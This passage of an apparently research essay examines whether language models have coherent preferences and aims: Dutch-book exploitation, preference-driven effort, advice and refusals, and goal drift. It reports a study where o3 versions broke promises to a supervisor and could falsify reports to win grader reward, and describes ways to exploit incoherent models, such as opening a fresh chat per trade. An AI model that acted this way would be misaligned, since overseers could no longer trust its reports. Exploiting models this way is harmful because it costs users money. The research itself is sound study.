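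The Twenty Questions result is the best evidence of these that inconsistency makes a model worse at what it is trying to do. It also fits the ecological view, because the harm is failure at a task and involves no trader. The protein game is less clear evidence, because a model that gets the arithmetic wrong there is simply inaccurate.

### From a Dutch book on paper to a real loss

None of these Dutch books cost a model any money. Andrews and Sarkar stress that nobody could trade on the forecasts they collected. Paleka and colleagues calculated profits without making any trades, and Filbry and colleagues also built their Dutch books from stated probabilities.

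According to Andrews, *Dutch books and money pumps*, a 2025 paper by Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper, shows how to exploit models by building Dutch books from their incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their intransitive preferences, and how to correct the models' outputs afterwards. An assistant might not go through with the losing trades, though, because a model's stated probabilities don't fully explain its decisions, as Yamin and colleagues found for medical diagnosis in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026).

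The evidence about beliefs may not carry over to preferences either. Training on real events pulls a model's probabilities toward the truth, and true beliefs are consistent with one another. A model's ranking of kayaks and asteroid strikes has no truth to match, so nothing similar pulls it toward consistency, and there is no equivalent of the 0.91 correlation. The clearest sign of a possible loss from incoherent preferences is still the kind of pricing error that Tak and colleagues found, in which Qwen3 would pay more for a mug than it would accept to sell one.

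People in the arbitrage experiments mostly stopped reversing their preferences after a few losing trades. A model may be able to do something similar within a conversation. When Filbry and colleagues asked models for related probabilities in separate chats, they could usually make a Dutch book in more than half of the cases. When they asked in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Someone trying to exploit a model would therefore do better to start a new chat for each trade.

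Gustafsson's caution about better-informed traders applies to a trader who has read the model's answers in other sessions and so knows more than the model. The trader's profit doesn't necessarily show that the model is irrational, but the model's user still loses money.

Average rates of incoherence are also a poor guide to risk because a trader can ask an AI unlimited questions. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three of Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes. If only one triple in a thousand formed a cycle, there would still be more than 20,000 cycles, and a trader could find them by having a program ask about all 124,750 pairs, far more than any human subject would sit through. Many of these cycles would be worthless to the trader, because the model barely prefers one option to another and wouldn't pay to switch. But the trader needs only one cycle that is reliable and involves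 things the model is allowed to buy and sell.

That last condition makes the cost depend heavily on the environment. An assistant that orders groceries can't lose money through its preferences about asteroids. Its developer can also limit losses by capping the size of trades, keeping a record that every session can read, or retraining the model after noticing losses. For bets on events, a model can prevent Dutch books with a margin equal to the guaranteed profit per claim, which it adds to its probability when selling and subtracts when buying. For GPT-OSS-120B, a margin of 1 cent would have covered the average profit on 94 of the 100 stock-days. Mistral Small 3.2 would have needed about 20 cents on average, which would make most of its prices useless.

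As Bales pointed out, people can exploit even a coherent agent by lying to it or knowing more than it does. Suppose a model prices a claim that pays $1 at 40 cents and adds a margin of 1 cent. If the true chance of a payout is 50%, a trader who knows this can buy the claim for 41 cents and make 9 cents on average. Zhang (2025) found in *Language Model Agents Under Attack* that some customers can talk customer-service models into concessions the company never authorised.

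A direct test would use two versions of one model, equally accurate but differing in coherence. Each would manage a budget in two markets, one with a trader looking for inconsistencies to exploit and one without. If Arkes and colleagues are right, the more coherent version should earn more only in the market with the trader. If it earned more in both, incoherence would reduce earnings even when no one exploits it. The test would also need to vary whether the models remember earlier trades, since the human experiments suggest that memory could remove much of the difference in earnings.

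## Whether stated preferences guide what a model does

Giving models budgets to manage would also test the questionnaires' assumption that a model tries to bring about what it says it prefers. Goal incoherence is a conflict among a system's aims that makes the system work against those aims across situations, so a system without aims can't have it. If a model ranks the end of a war above a kayak but would do nothing to bring about either, a cycle in its ranking is only a flaw in its answers. Mazeika and colleagues' open-ended questions don't show whether models act on their stated preferences, because they measured only what a model says it would do.

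### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they rank highly. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' utility fitting on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes came from four separate lists. Three were about saving some number of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species, and the fourth contained political policies.

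These models did well by the coherence standard. Fitting each model and list separately gave 28 sets of utilities, which on average predicted 94.4% of the choices in pairs left out of the fitting. The worst set predicted 88.9%. The rankings also passed checks for transitivity. Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve, since a choice between saving 1,000 people and saving one is easy to predict, but the utilities also predicted 92.1% of choices between policies.

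The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For every comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged which text was better, without seeing the promised outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to compare other pairs of prompts:

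| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons the first won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for maximum effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

Asking for effort reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred outcome did so in none. The 95% confidence interval for the preferred outcome runs from 48.7% to 53.6%. The preferred outcome could have a small effect, but probably less than a seventh as large as the effect of asking for effort. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

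The models had room to write better, since the appeal for effort beat a plain competition prompt, but the preferred outcomes did not beat that prompt (they won 48.6% of comparisons with it). The experiment used writing because Ackerman found that urging models to do their best didn't raise their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding.

A harder objection is that companies train models to do good work for everyone, which may have made the models' effort independent of their preferences. A professional translator doesn't translate worse because she dislikes her client's favourite charity. Ackerman replies that all the earlier experiments of this kind he knows of also used models with such training, and that he sees no reason to expect models without it to act on their preferences better. His reply doesn't refute the objection, and it would help to know how people behave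 in the same competition. But anyone who makes the objection already accepts that the preferences don't guide this kind of work.

The models may also have realised that no sponsor existed. Ackerman answers that their written reasoning rarely showed this suspicion, and that they did worse work when the same kind of prompt included a harmful outcome, such as research on bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. The second point is weaker than it looks, because a model trained to avoid bioweapons might write worse whenever a prompt mentions them, whether or not it believes the sponsor is real.

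The harmful outcomes also complicate the conclusion. Zhou and Ackerman didn't measure how the models would rank these outcomes, but presumably they would rank them very low. If so, a strong enough dislike can affect a model's work, even though ordinary differences in preference don't. The main comparison also contains a hint of this. In the tenth of pairs with the largest gap in utility, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time, and Ackerman thinks the models did worse work for policies they strongly disliked. Across all the pairs, though, larger gaps brought no reliable advantage.

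### Advice and refusals

Preferences seem to have more influence on what a model recommends. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five unnamed leading models compare 72 possible donation recipients. The resulting rankings closely matched those the models gave when asked to rank half the recipients directly. In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two recipients to support. The correlation between a model's preferences and its advice was between 0.94 and 0.98.

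That result is less impressive than it sounds, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The prompt also said the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

The refusals are more interesting because nobody had asked the models to refuse. All five refused more often when the recipients ranked lower, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. When three of the models refused to advise on the recipients they ranked highest, they nearly always gave the reason that the decision was personal, but they gave that reason only 51% to 61% of the time for the recipients they ranked lowest. Still, training that makes a model cautious about controversial organisations might both lower their rank and make it refuse more often, without the model aiming to harm them. Slama and colleagues think their results probably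 reflect associations learned in training.

They also tested whether models work better for recipients they prefer. They told the models that correct answers to yes-or-no questions about short passages would earn a donation for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. The effects were smaller than one percentage point. On harder tasks that required tools such as web search, the researchers found no effect, but with only ten recipients they could have missed a small effect. Ackerman's appeals for more effort failed, which suggests that models already do their best on questions with a right answer. If so, accuracy is a poor measure of their preferences.

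Predictions from questionnaires can fail in games too. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict the final round of several games, when players no longer have to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own earnings. Errors about a partner's earnings or the environment varied by game and model.

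There is better evidence that something inside a model produces its choices between tasks. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes a pattern in the internal activations of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B that tracks which of two tasks the model will pick, even when a new prompt changes its preferences. According to MATS, a research training programme, a probe that researchers trained on the helpful assistant can predict and steer the choices of very different characters, including an evil one with roughly opposite preferences. Because steering changes the choice, the link between the pattern and the choice is more than a correlation. But a model picks a task in a single answer, and the pattern may not influence how hard it works to bring something about.

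### Likeliest answers and most valued acts

The philosopher Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a language model's preferences must be intransitive, however capable the model becomes. An agent chooses the act it expects to be best, but a next-word predictor outputs the description of an act that is most likely to come next, which may not describe the act it values most.

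Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to text that ranks three acts ABC, from best to worst, and 20% each to BCA, CAB and CBA. It then favours A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 60%, like the model that drew rankings from a bag of slips. If it always outputs the more likely answer, its choices form a cycle.

An agent that was equally unsure which ranking was right would avoid the cycle. Say that an act is worth 1 if it ranks first, 0.8 if it ranks second and 0 if it ranks last. The expected values are then

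- A: 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56
- B: 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68
- C: 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56

The agent chooses B over A, although "A" is the more likely answer. Each act has a single expected value, so the agent's preferences can't be circular.

Goldstein assumes that a model's probabilities across questions could all come from the same uncertainty about the ranking, and that this uncertainty is spread over enough different rankings. Because the second assumption can fail, "never" is too strong for any particular set of options. If one ranking has more than half the probability, the likelier answer to every comparison matches that ranking. Even if every division of the probability among the six possible rankings of three acts is equally likely, the likelier answers form a cycle only one time in 16.

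Measured rates are even lower in some tests, at under 3% for both GPT-4o's preferences and Zarei and colleagues' summaries. Goldstein is probably right that most models have a cycle somewhere, since there are so many possible questions. But he accepts that nobody knows how widespread the incoherence is, and that scattered cycles needn't rule out beliefs and desires, since people may have such cycles too.

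His argument also depends on how the model learned its probabilities. Companies usually follow text prediction with reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a high reward more likely. Goldstein calls this irrelevant in a footnote, because the model still outputs probabilities over words. But those probabilities no longer reflect only what a writer would be likely to say. In a common version, the training maximises reward and charges a penalty for moving away from the original probabilities. The ideal result is

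new probability of answer a ∝ original probability of a × e^(r(a)/β)

where r(a) is the reward for the answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model originally answers "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40%, "B" earns one more point of reward, and β is 0.5. The training multiplies the odds of "B" by e², about 7.4, so the model now answers "B" 83% of the time. If each act earns the same reward in every comparison, and the differences in reward are large enough, the model's likeliest answers follow a single ranking.

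This weakens the argument when it is applied to actions that developers reward, such as writing code that passes its tests. It weakens the argument much less for choices between kayaks and asteroid strikes, which presumably earn no reward in training. When making those choices, a model may still be predicting what someone would say.

A model that reasons before answering has another way to avoid the cycle. If it writes out the three expected values above, the most likely continuation is that it should choose B, and the act it is most likely to describe is then also the one it values most. Goldstein similarly allows that a model may stay consistent within one conversation if it can read its earlier answers.

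### Changing what a model believes

A researcher can look for an aim by observing how behaviour responds to a change in beliefs, without asking for a ranking or checking whether preferences satisfy the axioms. For example, a woman walking to the station to catch a train will change direction if she learns that the train leaves from somewhere else, but she has no reason to if she is only walking for exercise.

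*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used this idea to test whether models aim for high scores from their grader, the automated process that rates their answers during training. The grader normally rewards what the developer wants, so a model aiming for a high score behaves just like one aiming to do what the developer intended. To distinguish them, the researchers had to make the model believe that the grader rewarded something different from what the developer wanted.

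Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model couldn't just imitate what it read. Both copies then got a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but they could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

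The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Beliefs about the grader had a much larger effect on the late version, both in this test and in a second one where the models could falsify a report. In some cases the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that leadership wanted honesty, then chose what it thought would score well.

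A capable model may recognise a test if the grader's wishes are simply put in the prompt, so the researchers did not rely on that alone. In one trial, a model said it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. The researchers also had to make the grader's wishes conflict with another party's, because a model that learned only that graders like a certain coding style might adopt it on the assumption that users would like it too.

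They checked the method by training three versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly toward the grader, possibly because the original model already leaned that way. The method also detected a change in a version that Redwood Research, a separate organisation, had trained with rewards that led it to cheat on coding tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one.

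This is the most direct evidence here that a language model can have an aim, though the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The extra training may also have changed more than the models' beliefs. The method can't show whether the grader's approval is a model's final aim or a means to something else.

An aim like this could explain why preferred outcomes had so little effect on the quality of writing. A model that aims for high marks has no reason to write a better essay for one charity than for another, because the charity doesn't affect the marks. It might still respond to an appeal for effort if it treated the appeal as a sign that only excellent work would score well. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same models.

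A model that aims for high marks could also do badly on a questionnaire about outcomes. If it thinks no answer will score better than another, its aim gives it no reason to choose either a kayak or $5,000, so the order or wording of the options may decide its answer. Its answers could then form cycles even while it consistently pursued high marks in everything it was graded on. A chess program is a simpler case, since it plays to win against every opponent but has no preferences about kayaks or money.

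### Keeping to a goal over a long task

If a model has an aim, it should keep pursuing it when a task takes many steps. In Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business, results vary widely between runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that capable models make a profit in most runs, but that every model sometimes gets stuck in a destructive loop, from which it rarely recovers. These breakdowns don't clearly become more likely as the model's memory of the conversation fills up.

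Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern when they split each model's answers to the same question by length of reasoning. Answers with longer reasoning were about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning, but a larger share of their error was erratic. The question's difficulty can't explain this, since it was the same for both groups. Larger models were less erratic on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were as erratic as smaller models or more so.

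A model may have a consistent aim even when its results are erratic, just as a beginner at chess may want to win every game and still lose in a different way each time. The method also requires a correct answer, so it can't identify an aim that nobody has specified. For open-ended questions about safety, Hägele and colleagues could report only how much a model's answers varied.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the aim itself by tracking how models invested. Each model managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from other people pressed it to reduce emissions instead. The "goal drift" score ranged from 0, when all the money was in stocks that served the assigned goal, to 1, when it was all in stocks that worked against it. Every model tested except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near 0 for 30 steps.

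Many models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and most models' behavior varied a lot between runs. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The models that drifted may have been continuing the pattern in their context, as a text predictor would.

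These experiments test whether a model keeps to a goal that someone has given it, so drift may show only that it follows instructions badly. But they also show that asking a model what its goal is can miss drift. In another version, Menon and colleagues had the models minimise emissions and then switch to maximising profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, most of the models correctly identified the new goal and invested new money in profitable stocks. However, they kept the environmental stocks they already held, although they had been instructed to use the whole budget.
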